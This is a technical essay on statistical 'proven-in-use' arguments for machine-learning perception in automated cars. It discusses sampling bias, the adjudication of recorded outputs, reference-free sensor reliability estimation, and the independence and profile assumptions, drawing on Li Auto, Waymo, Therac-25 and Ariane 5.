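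Disagreement works well for finding failures. In *Arguing Machines* (2017), researchers trained a neural network on real driving with Tesla's Autopilot engaged, then compared its output with Autopilot's. The disagreement between the two predicted with 90.4 percent accuracy when the driver or Autopilot would end automated driving. Carmakers also search existing recordings for failures. An engineer in *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023) describes collecting hundreds of thousands of kilometres of data for an emergency brake, defining a hazardous event such as unnecessary full braking, and searching the data for everything that triggers it.

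The same triggers distort a failure rate. Suppose the detector misses 30 pedestrians in the carmaker's 30,000 encounters, a true rate of 0.1 percent. The cars upload an encounter only when the driver brakes hard, which happens 300 times and includes 20 of the misses. In the other ten, the driver saw the pedestrian early and slowed gently. An analyst who divides the 20 misses by the 300 uploads gets 6.7 percent, about 67 times the true rate. Dividing by all 30,000 encounters gives 0.067 percent, which is a third too low. This second mistake is more dangerous because the count of misses looks complete.

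A random sample of the remaining encounters corrects the estimate. If the cars also upload one in ten of the other 29,700, the sample will contain one of the ten hidden misses on average, and the analyst counts it ten times. In general, each uploaded failure counts in inverse proportion to its chance of being uploaded:

*p̂* = (1/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ/π*ᵢ*

Here *N* is the total number of encounters, π*ᵢ* is the probability that the car uploads encounter *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the detector failed and 0 otherwise. The sum covers the uploaded encounters. In the example, it is 20/1 + 1/0.1 = 30, which gives the true rate of 0.1 percent. The formula works only if every encounter has some chance of being uploaded. With the braking trigger alone, gentle encounters have none. The carmaker also has to know each π*ᵢ*, which is difficult when triggers compare a scene with the existing collection, because the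 chance of keeping an ordinary scene shrinks as the collection grows.

The car also cannot pick encounters at random unless it recognises them, and it may have missed the ones that matter. So it has to save random stretches of driving for reviewers to search for pedestrians. The 3,000 cars drive 1.2 million hours a year, with one encounter every 40 hours. A 1 percent sample is 12,000 hours of video containing about 300 encounters. Even if the detector got all of them right, the sample would show only that the failure probability is below 1 in 100 at 95 percent confidence, and the carmaker's target is a hundred times lower.

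Random sampling is therefore too expensive as the main source of evidence, but it is useful for checking the triggers. For instance, the radar can mark likely encounters without the camera, and a modest random sample can show how many the radar misses. The carmaker also needs the total hours and kilometres from every car, including those that uploaded nothing.

### Li Auto's silent brake

Li Auto's programme follows the carmaker's plan quite closely. Its learned emergency brake first covered 10 million km in shadow mode. The cars logged each decision to brake with its full context. Reviewers judged every decision, and a team of experts then checked their judgements. There were more than 100 correct decisions for each false one. The company also enabled braking on hundreds of thousands of cars, which drove over a billion km in six months.

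Wang and colleagues report 35 percent more distance driven per accident than with the older rule-based brake, which is about 26 percent fewer accidents per kilometre. They counted accidents using customer reports and impact sensors in the bodywork. Because of a compliance review, they published only the relative improvement.

The shadow result is good evidence about false alarms but almost none about misses, because reviewers examined only the moments when the system decided to brake. A system that reacted only to the most obvious tenth of hazards could achieve the same ratio of 100 to 1. The ratio does not give the number of false alarms per kilometre, although Li Auto would need only the raw count to calculate it. The system also relies on other software to track the positions and speeds of road users, so it cannot respond to a pedestrian whom that software has missed.

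The impact sensors make the later phase more informative because they register a collision whether or not the brake activated. But by then the brake was already active in customers' cars. The silent phase was also short for such a large fleet. It covered 10 million km, about as far as the cars later drove every two days.

### Waymo's public record

Waymo publishes far more data, but it covers the whole vehicle. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* puts the fleet at over 4,000 robotaxis in 15 US cities. Internally, an ML system called the Critic searches the driving logs for poor behaviour, and Waymo uses what it finds to train the next version. Training is the purpose that this kind of trigger-based selection suits best.

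Waymo (2025) lists four public data files in its release notes. They give the miles driven in each location, the individual crashes with their federal report numbers, and comparisons with human drivers, so an outsider has both the failures and the exposure. The threshold for a crash is low, since a federal order in force since 2021 covers any physical contact with a vehicle, person or object, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Waymo reports that in 41 percent of the reported crashes, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. The federal rules changed in June 2025, so an analyst who sees the number of reports rise or fall has to check whether the cars or the rules caused the change.

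Critics find the record too coarse. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University quoted by Infobae, argues that aggregate dashboards can serve as publicity and play down edge cases and minor incidents. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body of the US insurance industry, examined 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024 and found a crash rate 68 percent below that of human drivers, but Clubic reports that the rate in Austin was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers. The institute's president, David Harkey, considers current data collection inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

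A more basic limitation for a proven-in-use argument about the ML model that plans the trajectories is that the public files omit the validation layer's rejections. If the layer rejects a dangerous trajectory and the car drives on safely, the files record only the safe miles. An assessor of the model would need the number of rejections and the model version that caused each one.

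## Deciding whether a recorded output was right

The statistics in a proven-in-use argument are based on a count of successes and failures, but outputs recorded on the road don't come labeled as either. If the log says "no pedestrian" for a wet street at dusk, the carmaker still has to find out whether a person was there.

Reviewers can check a reported pedestrian fairly easily because they know which part of which image to look at, but a missed pedestrian could be anywhere in the fleet's 1.2 million hours of driving. Methods for checking outputs differ mainly in how well they find misses.

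### Rules and reviewers

Salako and Muhammad want engineers to apply the rule for a correct output without using the component's own score. The carmaker's rule sets a deadline based on the stopping distance, about 18 metres at 50 km/h, but it also needs to cover cases where no detector could meet that deadline, such as when a child runs into the car's path from behind a van ten metres ahead. Otherwise, reviewers have to improvise, and people who built the detector may be inclined to excuse it. The carmaker could reasonably leave these encounters out of the detector's record and count them against the whole car instead, provided it decides this before anyone looks at the results.

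The choice of rule can change the result a great deal, as the US Safety Pilot shows. In *Independent Evaluation of Light-Vehicle Safety Applications Based on Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communications*, Nodine, Stevens and colleagues (2015) evaluated warnings that cars generated from each other's radio messages. They used video to sort the warnings by the position of the vehicle that had triggered them, and counted a forward-collision warning as valid if that vehicle was in the car's path. By this rule, only about a third of forward-collision warnings were valid, and 10 percent of those triggered by stopped vehicles.

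It is easy to judge from video where another vehicle is, but a nearby vehicle is not always a threat. Of the blind-spot and lane-change alerts, 54 percent concerned a vehicle in the next lane. In about half of those cases, the driver had just passed the other vehicle and was pulling away from it. Counting an alert as valid only when there was an actual threat would cut the valid share to roughly 27 percent on the same recordings.

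Nodine and colleagues also searched for missed alerts, moments when the basic conditions for a warning were met but the car gave none. They found no missed forward-collision warnings, one missed blind-spot or lane-change alert, and eleven possible misses by the intersection warning when a car set off from a standstill. This search works only if the recorded data show that the conditions were met. If the data put another vehicle in the wrong lane, both the warning system and the search could miss it.

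Human review is practical for encounters the carmaker has already located. At two minutes each, 30,000 encounters take 1,000 hours. Watching all 1.2 million hours of driving to find pedestrians that nothing has flagged would take one person about 700 years of full-time work, so the carmaker needs some automatic help to find misses.

### Stronger models and other sensors

A large model in a data centre can work without the time and power limits of a car's computer, and it can use frames recorded after the moment being judged. A person who covers a few pixels at 40 metres is obvious at 10 metres, and the model can trace them back through the earlier frames to find when they entered the car's path. This makes it much better than the car's detector at finding distant or briefly hidden people. It is not necessarily better at recognising someone in an unusual costume or a wheelchair, especially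 if its developers trained it on the same labelled images as the detector.

Another sensor gives a more independent view. Radar still works when low sun blinds a camera, so it can reveal pedestrians the camera missed in the glare. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that redundancy can fail when a fault affects the data before the car combines them. Delayed data or a wrong calibration can put objects in the wrong place while each sensor still appears to work normally. At 50 km/h, a delay of 0.2 seconds shifts an object by 2.8 metres, which is enough to make a timely report look late or a late one look timely.

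Using different data does not guarantee different errors either. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) describes an experiment in which neural networks viewed three-dimensional digits from different directions, as a stand-in for different sensors. The results indicated that errors cannot be assumed to be independent. As the paper acknowledges, digits differ greatly from camera and radar data, so the experiment gives a reason to measure the dependence between real sensors but does not estimate it.

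### The driver as a reference

When a detector reports nothing, the hard braking that prompts a car to upload a recording could also serve as a rough check on whether the detector was right. But drivers also brake for traffic lights, and they may not need to brake for a pedestrian they saw early.

In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how well a similar signal works for lane keeping. They analysed 39,800 seconds of driving in 13 production vehicle models and estimated when the lane markings were hard for a camera to detect. A hard steering input followed within three seconds in only 29 percent of those seconds and in about 6 percent of the others. Since the markings were hard to detect in an estimated 13 percent of all seconds, more than half of the hard steering inputs came when the markings were not hard to detect.

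Driver behaviour is useful for finding recordings to review, but it is too unreliable to settle whether an output was right, because drivers also respond to the road itself. Drivers steered hard after 27 percent of the seconds in which the dashboard showed a detected lane but a separate vision system had low confidence, compared with 6 percent when both indicated a visible lane. The difference disappeared once Yang and colleagues accounted for the steering that the road required. Pedestrian detection has a similar problem, because people often cross at junctions where drivers would slow down anyway.

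### What happened next

Sometimes the later recording shows whether an output was right. Salako and Muhammad call a verdict *factual* if it rests on what happened, and *counterfactual* if the analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. Their sample log contains both kinds of verdict. The monitor's intervention is correct only if continuing would violate a safety condition that the engineers specified beforehand.

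| Entry | Distance to object | Monitor's output | Correct output | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 417 | 24.6 m | Allow | Allow | Factual | Correct |
| 418 | 23.9 m | Intervene | Intervene | Counterfactual | Correct |
| 419 | 23.1 m | Intervene | Intervene | Counterfactual | Correct |
| 420 | 22.4 m | Intervene | Allow | Counterfactual | False alarm |
| 421 | 21.6 m | Allow | Allow | Factual | Correct |
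| 422 | 20.9 m | Allow | Intervene | Factual | Missed danger |

In entry 422, the monitor allowed the manoeuvre and the later data showed a violation of the safety condition, so the monitor had missed a danger. In entry 420, the monitor intervened, so the analyst has to use data logged before the intervention to simulate what would have happened without it. The simulated car continues safely, so the intervention counts as a false alarm.

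A factual verdict also requires that no later intervention changed the outcome. In entry 417, the car was 3.3 seconds from the object at the recorded closing speed, and the monitor intervened about a tenth of a second later. If that intervention slowed the car, the analyst would need a simulation for this entry as well.

The same condition makes the pedestrian detector hard to judge. When it misses somebody in the car's path, the driver will almost always brake, so the recording doesn't show whether the car would otherwise have hit the person. A factual verdict on that question is therefore harder to obtain for dangerous encounters than for harmless ones.

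Predictions are easier to check because the outcome can be observed later. Salako and Muhammad cite a study by Farid and colleagues of a monitor for trajectory predictions, which estimate where other road users will go. Farid and colleagues compared each prediction with the path the road user then took, so nobody had to watch video to decide whether a cyclist had turned left. Without using the monitor's output, they labelled the errors that mattered for the driving task. This method works less well if the car's own behaviour influenced the cyclist, who might have turned differently had the car manoeuvred differently.

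Schwall and colleagues used public-road data from automated vehicles to construct the trajectories the vehicles would otherwise have followed, and modelled how other road users might have reacted. A counterfactual verdict can depend on these assumed reactions. Suppose a driver at 50 km/h brakes 25 metres before a pedestrian who needs another 3 metres to clear the car's path. Without braking, the car would arrive in 1.8 seconds. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second would still be in the way, but one who noticed the car and sped up to 1.8 metres per second would just have cleared the path. An analyst should run the simulation with a range of plausible reactions and mark the verdict as uncertain if it changes between them.

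### Estimating error rates without an answer key

All these references make mistakes. Another approach is to estimate all the sources' error rates together from how they agree and disagree. In *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018) propose doing this for the ordinary sensors in a fleet. They record, at each moment, which sensors report an object in a limited area around the car, without knowing whether one is really there.

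If the sensors' errors are independent, the probability of a particular pattern of reports *y* is

Pr(*y*) = *q* ∏ *D*ᵢ^*y*ᵢ (1 − *D*ᵢ)^(1 − *y*ᵢ) + (1 − *q*) ∏ *F*ᵢ^*y*ᵢ (1 − *F*ᵢ)^(1 − *y*ᵢ)

Here *q* is the probability that an object is present, *D*ᵢ is the probability that sensor *i* reports an object when one is present, *F*ᵢ is the probability that it reports one when none is present, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if it reports an object and 0 otherwise. The statistician looks for the values of *q*, *D*ᵢ and *F*ᵢ that best explain how often each pattern of reports occurs. Berk and colleagues add parameters for dependence between the sensors.

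A simplified example with only the detector and the radar shows why agreement is informative. Suppose the detector misses 30 of 30,000 pedestrians, and the radar detects 27,000 of them without false reports. If the errors are independent, about 27 of the detector's misses will be among the pedestrians that the radar detected. Dividing 27 by 27,000 gives 0.1 percent, which is the detector's true failure rate, although nobody has checked the other 3,000 pedestrians.

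But if parked vans hid 24 of the 30 missed pedestrians from both sensors, only 6 misses would be among the 27,000, and the estimate would fall to 0.022 percent, less than a quarter of the true rate. The radar's overall detection rate would be unchanged, but it would fail to detect most of the people the detector misses.

*Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2019) shows with synthetic data that its method recovers the correct reliabilities, including the dependence between sensors, if the statistical model is adequate. It describes checking the model without a reference truth as the main challenge. With three sensors, the data leave no spare information to check a model that assumes independent errors. Three yes-or-no signals produce eight patterns, whose frequencies must add up to one, so the data supply seven independent numbers.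 The model also has seven unknowns: one for how often an object is present and two error rates for each sensor. It can therefore normally reproduce the data even if the independence assumption is false.

Yang and colleagues based their lane-keeping estimates on a model of this kind, with the dashboard status, the separate vision system and the driver's steering as its three signals. They estimate that these signals catch 47, 80 and 29 percent of hard-to-see seconds, respectively. Treating the vision system as the reference gives a similar figure for the dashboard status, 45 percent, so that estimate depends little on the drivers. But the car's own camera and the separate system recorded the same road, and glare could cause errors in both. In that case the true shares would be lower.

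Five sensors give 31 independent numbers, while the model with independent errors has 11 unknowns, so a statistician can add some parameters for dependence and still check the fit. In *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tried the approach on object data from Waymo. Some of their estimates were close to the sensors' reliabilities, but the results were not robust to changes in the parameters. Without reference truth, a carmaker would not know which parameters had given the close estimates.

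Even slight dependence between sensors' errors can have a large effect, as a calculation with a model from Berk and colleagues shows. They consider three sensors that pass on an object only if at least two report it, and require the system to miss an object no more than once in a billion hours. If the errors are independent, each sensor may miss an object about 1.5 times in 1,000 hours, which engineers can test in on the order of 1,000 hours. If instead, when one sensor misses an object, another also misses it 1 percent of the time, each sensor may miss only about 3.4 objects in 100 million hours, a rate more than 40,000 times lower. Demonstrating that rate at 95 percent confidence would take nearly 90 million failure-free hours.

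Berk and colleagues expect only weak dependence between radar, camera and lidar, because the sensors work on different physical principles. They say that with weak dependence the requirement would still be considerably lower than for testing the whole system, and in this example it is lower by a factor of about 34. They leave the strength of the dependence to future research, so the carmaker would have to measure it on a sample with trustworthy verdicts. Reference-free assessment also needs such a sample, but can then extend its results to a whole fleet.

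### What missed failures do to the bound

Salako and Muhammad assume that the verdicts are credible and do not model errors in them. The simplest kind of error is easy to add. Suppose adjudication catches each failure with probability *c*, independently of the others, and never marks a correct output as wrong. A failure then enters the record with probability *cp* per encounter instead of *p*. A record of *n* encounters without a failure limits only *cp*, so at confidence level *C* the bound on the true failure probability is

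*p* ≤ −ln(1 − *C*) / (*cn*)

If adjudication catches every failure, 30,000 clean encounters give an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 10,000 at 95 percent confidence. If it catches only 80 percent of failures, the bound rises to 1.25 in 10,000 and the carmaker misses its target. The carmaker would then need 37,500 clean encounters, which would take about three more months of driving.

The correction is simple if the carmaker knows *c*, but *c* is hard to measure. It is the share of the *detector's failures* that the reference catches, which can be far below the share of all pedestrians it detects. In the example with the parked vans, the radar detects 90 percent of pedestrians but only 6 of the detector's 30 misses, so *c* is 0.2 if the radar is the only reference. In that case, 30,000 apparently clean encounters support a bound no tighter than 5 in 10,000.

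A second reviewer helps less than expected because both reviewers tend to overlook the same pedestrians. Suppose 24 of the 30 missed pedestrians are in plain view, and a reviewer has a 95 percent chance of catching each one. The other six are half hidden, and the chance for each is 20 percent. One reviewer will find 24 of the 30 on average, or 80 percent. Two reviewers would find 96 percent between them if their errors were completely independent, but in this example they find about 26, or 87 percent.

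Comparing the two reviewers also overstates how many misses they catch. The second will find about 22 of the 24 misses the first found, which suggests a catch rate of 91 percent instead of the true 80. Their agreement mainly shows that they are consistent on the easy cases.

Reviewers can also mark a correct output as a failure. This error is safer because it makes the bound too pessimistic, but each false failure lengthens the required record as much as a real miss would, so every apparent failure is worth checking a second time. The carmaker should also recheck a random sample of apparent successes with the same scrutiny. Otherwise, the second check can only remove failures from the record.

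### Errors that leave no trace

The calculation with *c* does not work for failures caused by a blind spot that the detector and its reference share. For those failures *c* is zero, so no number of encounters without a detected failure can put an upper bound on their rate.

Suppose the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, ten times the carmaker's limit. If adjudication catches 80 percent of the misses, about 24 will appear in 30,000 encounters, and the detector will clearly exceed the limit. Even a catch rate of 20 percent would reveal about six. But if the offline model was trained on the same images and misses exactly the same people, both models output "no pedestrian" each time. The log then contains no failures, and the analyst calculates an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the miss rate. Collecting more data makes the error worse. After 3 million encounters the log still contains no failures,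 and the bound falls to 1 in a million, a thousand times below the true rate.

These misses may not even be counted as encounters if the carmaker uses the offline model both to find pedestrians and to judge the detector, because the count then leaves out anyone whom both overlook. Using the radar for both jobs is a further problem inside a safety envelope, where the radar is also the checker. If the camera and radar both miss a pedestrian, the envelope doesn't trigger emergency braking and the miss isn't recorded as a failure.

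To find shared errors, the carmaker needs a reference with different weaknesses. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) cites work that uses drones as reference sensors. A drone's camera can see a person behind a parked van, but it can cover only a few streets for a few hours. Engineers can also stage encounters on a test track, where they know the right answer because they placed the dummy themselves. Berk and colleagues have used controlled tests to learn how weather, light and other conditions affect sensors, but point out that engineers must already know which conditions matter and be able to measure them.

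## The assumptions that link past outputs to future performance

Suppose the carmaker has used reviewers, drones and staged tests to confirm that its detector reported the pedestrian in time in all 30,000 encounters. The bound of 1 failure in 10,000 is a claim about future encounters, and it follows from the record only if they resemble the recorded ones in certain ways. Engineers disagree about how close the resemblance has to be.

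### Why a deterministic program can fail at random

A network with fixed weights is deterministic, so the same images always produce the same report. Giving it a failure probability can therefore seem odd, and some engineers think it is a mistake. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object that software does not corrode or wear out as mechanical parts do. They add that the aviation standard DO-178C rejects the statistical methods that IEC 61508 accepts.

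A program's failures are usually treated as random because its inputs are. *Guidelines for statistical testing*, which Strigini and Littlewood wrote for the European Space Agency in 1997, treats every input a program could receive as a point in an "input space". Some points always produce a wrong output, and a failure region is a group of these points that a single correction would remove. Nobody knows where all the failure regions lie or which input will come next. The failure probability is the chance that the next input falls in one of these regions, so it depends on the operational profile as well as the program, and the same detector can have different failure probabilities in Seville and Tromsø.

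*Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* (Ladkin, 2015) compares running a program to drawing balls from an urn. Each ball stands for one past run. It carries the number of the input and is white if the output was right and black if it was wrong. After each draw, the ball's colour is noted, and the ball is returned and the urn stirred. The colour of each ball is fixed, but the draw is random. The draws form a Bernoulli process, in which each trial has two possible outcomes, their probabilities don't change between trials, and no trial affects another. For functions that operate continuously, the counterpart is a Poisson process, in which failures occur at a constant average rate. This process is memoryless, so a component that has run for 1,000 hours is as likely to fail in the next hour as one that has just started.

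Ladkin uses an urn of balls labelled with inputs to show that the figures in Annex D of IEC 61508 can hold even when some inputs are more likely than others. One input can appear on thousands of balls and another on only one, as long as later draws come from the same urn. This contradicts a reliability expert's claim that the figures hold only if all inputs are equally likely.

### Five conditions

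The zero-failure formula supports a prediction under these conditions:

1. The failure probability stays the same from one demand to the next.
2. The demands are independent, so the result of one does not change the chances for another.
3. Future demands follow the same operational profile as the recorded ones.
4. The record contains every failure.
5. The component does not change.

Systems that shut down nuclear reactors come close to meeting these assumptions. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) explains that a year may pass between two demands on such a system, so one result should have no bearing on the next. The demand profile is also unusually well known, because a plant's safety analysis quantifies how often each kind of demand occurs (Bishop, 2017, *A Critical-System Assurance Manifesto*). Nobody has a comparable analysis of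 how often pedestrians step out from behind vans. The main software-based protection system of the Sizewell B reactor in Britain had to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, and statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence.

Daniels and Tudor give an apparent counterexample to the method, a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs. It works 65,535 times, then the counter wraps round to zero and the next run fails. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these runs were not Bernoulli trials, because each started from a different internal state. Engineers must first define a trial, including its starting state, and they usually make trials independent by resetting the memory before each one.

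Some programs have to remember earlier inputs, but engineers can often keep that memory within a single trial by making the trial longer. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a function that has to remember earlier temperature readings so that it can react when the temperature rises too fast. If the engineers count the whole sequence of readings as one input, nothing carries over to the next trial. The pedestrian detector's memory is another reason to count each whole encounter as one trial. The carmaker can check in the code that the detector no longer holds data on one pedestrian by the time the next appears.

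Daniels and Tudor also doubt that a million copies running for an hour each provide as much evidence as one copy running for a million hours. Ladkin considers the two equivalent in the relevant respects. But they differ in his own temperature-sensor example, where the half a million failure-free hours came from plants that restarted the software before the fault could build up. Similarly, a fleet that mostly makes half-hour trips provides little evidence about the sixth hour of a drive, unless the detector's state in that hour is the same as in the first.

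Ladkin and Littlewood's fourth condition is that every failure is detected, including those that another failure masks. Ladkin imagines a blind person who draws the balls and guesses their colours. About half the reports will be "black" even if every ball is white. In practice the carmaker has to correct its bound for the failures that adjudication misses.

### Identical or similar use

The main dispute is about the third condition. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the future distribution of inputs must be identical to the recorded one, not just similar. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches critical software into a hidden maintenance mode, where technicians can inspect its internal data but the software stops doing its normal job. The supplier knows the combination, but the customer may not, and the supplier leaves maintenance sessions out of the operating history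 because they seem irrelevant. If the customer's sensors occasionally deliver that combination, the software fails each time, even though all the other inputs match the recorded profile.

The damage depends on how often that input occurs. If it makes up 1 in 1,000 of the new demands, the failure probability is at least 1 in 1,000, however long the clean record. In general,

*p*_new ≤ *p*_old + δ

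where δ is the smallest share of the new demands that someone would have to replace to turn the new profile into the old one. A similar profile is therefore good enough if δ is small compared with the target. For the carmaker's target of 1 in 10,000, δ would have to be no more than a few in 100,000, and nobody can compare two cities' traffic that precisely. The inequality assumes the worst, namely that the detector fails on every demand that is new. An engineer who expects it to do better needs evidence from somewhere other than the record.

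Ladkin and Littlewood apply their rule even more strictly to an operating system with about 100 million failure-free hours, which a customer wants to use for a SIL 3 function. They count everything that happens from start-up to shutdown as a single input. Such a sequence almost never occurs twice, yet they conclude that exactly the recorded sequences would have to recur in future. No camera-based detector could meet this standard. It seems too strict, because new inputs can come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. For example, a poll of 1,000 voters is evidence about voters who were not polled, provided the 1,000 were chosen at random.

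Other statements by Ladkin are milder. *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* (Loebl, 2013) quotes a message in which he describes a German committee's draft that requires only the relevant statistical properties of past and future use to be identical. In 2022 Ladkin also accepted hidden modes, as long as their triggers occur at random in normal use, because the statistics then include the resulting failures.

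Schäbe and Braband think that urn models have led to needlessly restrictive requirements. They allow a program's state to depend on its entire history and look at its faults instead. Let *X*ᵢ(*t*) be the number of failures that fault *i* has caused by time *t*, with an average interval *a*ᵢ between them. The intervals can follow almost any pattern. The total is

*X*(*t*) = Σ *X*ᵢ(*t*)

Grigelionis showed in 1963 that this total approaches a Poisson process with rate λ = Σ 1/*a*ᵢ as the number of faults grows and each becomes rarer. Calls to a telephone exchange behave the same way. Each subscriber has habits, but the combined calls from thousands of subscribers look random.

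In practice, the theorem requires that the surroundings trigger faults at random, that each fault is rare and independent of the others, that conditions stay stable, and that the system restarts after a failure. Schäbe and Braband say the Poisson assumptions need only be plausible and hold approximately. They quote a 1975 paper in which Littlewood gave engineers "carte blanche" to assume a Poisson distribution in such cases. In a 2016 talk on his work with Littlewood, Ladkin also listed "some limit theorems" among the things that work.

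The two camps are therefore closer than they appear. The theorem shows that failures will arrive randomly at a steady rate, but that rate depends on how often the environment triggers each fault, so a new environment can change it. Schäbe and Braband accept this and require a representative environment, but they still disagree with Ladkin and Littlewood about how much an assessor has to prove. Bishop (2013), in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, accepts that random inputs cause random failures, but calls it "pretty tricky" to show that two environments are the same and doubts that anything can be claimed if they differ.

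Excessive strictness also has a drawback. Ladkin describes a company whose industrial sensors have had no software failures for decades. Its engineers wrote the software before IEC 61508 existed, so the standard nominally requires them to rewrite it for a new critical application. This would replace a program that has a long, good record with one that has almost no record.

### Therac-25 and Ariane 5

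Schäbe and Braband test their requirements on two well-known accidents. The first involves the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, of which 11 were in use. Its actual usage is unknown, so they assume 20 machine-years by January 1987, with 250 working days a year and 20 patients a day. That makes 100,000 treatments, and they place half of them before the first overdose on 3 June 1985. They count each treatment as one operating hour and compare the resulting 50,000 hours with the 300,000 hours for SIL 1. This count is generous, because it implies that each machine ran 20 hours a day. Eight-hour days would give only 20,000 hours before the first overdose.

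Treatments are the more natural unit of demand. At 95 percent confidence, 50,000 clean treatments support an upper bound of 6 overdoses in 100,000, or 3 in the next 50,000. On the same assumptions, there were six overdoses. This could be bad luck, since a machine exactly at the bound would produce six or more about 8 percent of the time. But the failure rate may also have risen. Operators needed practice before they could type fast enough to trigger the eight-second keystroke fault, so an unchanged program could have become more dangerous as the staff grew more skilled. That would violate the first condition.

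The other fault resembles Daniels and Tudor's counter. The program set a flag by adding one to it. When the flag occasionally overflowed to zero, the program skipped its safety checks. The mechanism was regular, but the failures looked random to someone in the clinic because treatments were not synchronized with the overflow. This supports Schäbe and Braband's view that an irregular environment can compensate for a program's internal memory.

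Ariane 5 inherited software from Ariane 4, which by one count made 116 flights of about an hour each. Of these, 113 succeeded and three failed for reasons other than the software. The total of 116 hours is less than a two-thousandth of what SIL 1 requires, and it overstates the record available when Ariane 5 failed in June 1996, because it includes flights up to 2003. A longer record would not have helped anyway, because Ariane 5 flew a different path.

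Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 accident as proof that a small change of profile can be catastrophic. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* objects that the inputs on Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 did not overlap at all. If so, the accident shows what happens when engineers ignore the method's conditions. They could also have found the problem without statistics. The original engineers had left the horizontal variable unprotected because they believed it was physically limited or had a large safety margin, and checking that assumption against the new flight path would have revealed the danger. A neural network contains no such explicit assumption for engineers to check.

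### A million frames and 5,000 encounters

The second condition, independence, causes the most obvious trouble for the pedestrian detector. Suppose that in two months the fleet records 5,000 encounters, each lasting ten seconds at 20 frames a second, and the detector is right in all one million frames.

| Unit | Clean results | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Compared with 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
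| Frame | 1,000,000 | 3 in a million | 33 times better |
| Encounter | 5,000 | 6 in 10,000 | 6 times worse |

Only the second row is usable. The carmaker's target concerns encounters, and the first row assumes that the frames are independent, which they are not. A person in a dark coat against a dark hedge looks much the same in all 200 frames, so a detector that misses them in one frame will probably miss them in the next. If the detector is either right in every frame of an encounter or wrong in every frame, the million frames contain only 5,000 independent results. The failure probability per frame could then also be as high as 6 in 10,000, which is 200 times the bound in the first row. *Guidelines for statistical testing* recommends counting a long stretch of closely related inputs as a single input.

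Clustering also matters because a car can cope with a few isolated missed frames but not with a long run of them. If a detector misses 1 frame in 100 and the misses are independent, the chance of ten misses in a row starting at any given frame is 1 in 10²⁰. If the misses always come in runs of ten, that chance is 1 in 1,000. The error rate per frame is the same in both cases, so it is almost useless as a measure of the danger.

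### Shared routes and shared weather

Counting encounters removes the dependence between frames, but the encounters may still depend on one another. Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000), in *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation*, complained that much of the literature on software reliability did not seriously address dependence between successive failures. In the carmaker's fleet, a commuter may meet all ten of the year's pedestrians at the same school crossing. If the ten results for each car always agreed, 30,000 encounters would amount to 3,000 independent ones, and the bound would be 1 in 1,000. The correct bound lies between this and 1 in 10,000.

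Weather is worse because it affects the whole fleet at once. Suppose a region has a week of freezing fog in one winter out of five. The fleet encounters about 600 pedestrians that week, and the detector misses 60 of them. Averaged over five years and 150,000 encounters, the failure probability is 4 in 10,000, four times the carmaker's limit. Yet four of the five years have no misses. If failures occurred independently at that average rate, the chance of a year without a miss would be about 1 in 160,000.

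More cars in the same region would not help, because they would all have the same mild winter. The carmaker needs more winters, or cars in regions with different weather. Schäbe and Braband's theorem doesn't help either, because it requires many small influences and fog is a single large one. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software can be very likely to pass long tests even when its failure probability is too high. Their calculation includes the assessor's doubt about independence.

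### Drift and modification

A frozen detector's inputs change over time. Cities install new street lamps, electric scooters become popular, and grit scratches the glass in front of the camera. Suppose the failure probability rises steadily during the year from 0.5 to 1.5 in 10,000. The record measures the average, 1 in 10,000, but the next year starts at 1.5. Analysts normally look for a trend by comparing early failures with late ones, which they can't do with a record that has no failures. They could instead track the distance at which the detector first reports pedestrians, since a shrinking distance would be a warning.

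If the carmaker knows how the mix of conditions has changed, it can correct for that. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes a procedure that sorts test cases into classes and re-weights the results by how often each class should occur in operation. Suppose a tenth of the recorded encounters happened at night, and the detector missed 1 pedestrian in 1,000 at night and none by day. The overall miss rate is 1 in 10,000. In a northern country where three tenths of encounters happen at night, it would be 3 in 10,000. The correction fails for a class with no recorded cases, and it cannot account for differences within a class. In *Statistical reliability assessment of software-based systems*, Korhonen, Pulkkinen and Haapanen (1997) warn that a wrong profile biases the estimate, especially when the tests come from a very small part of the input space.

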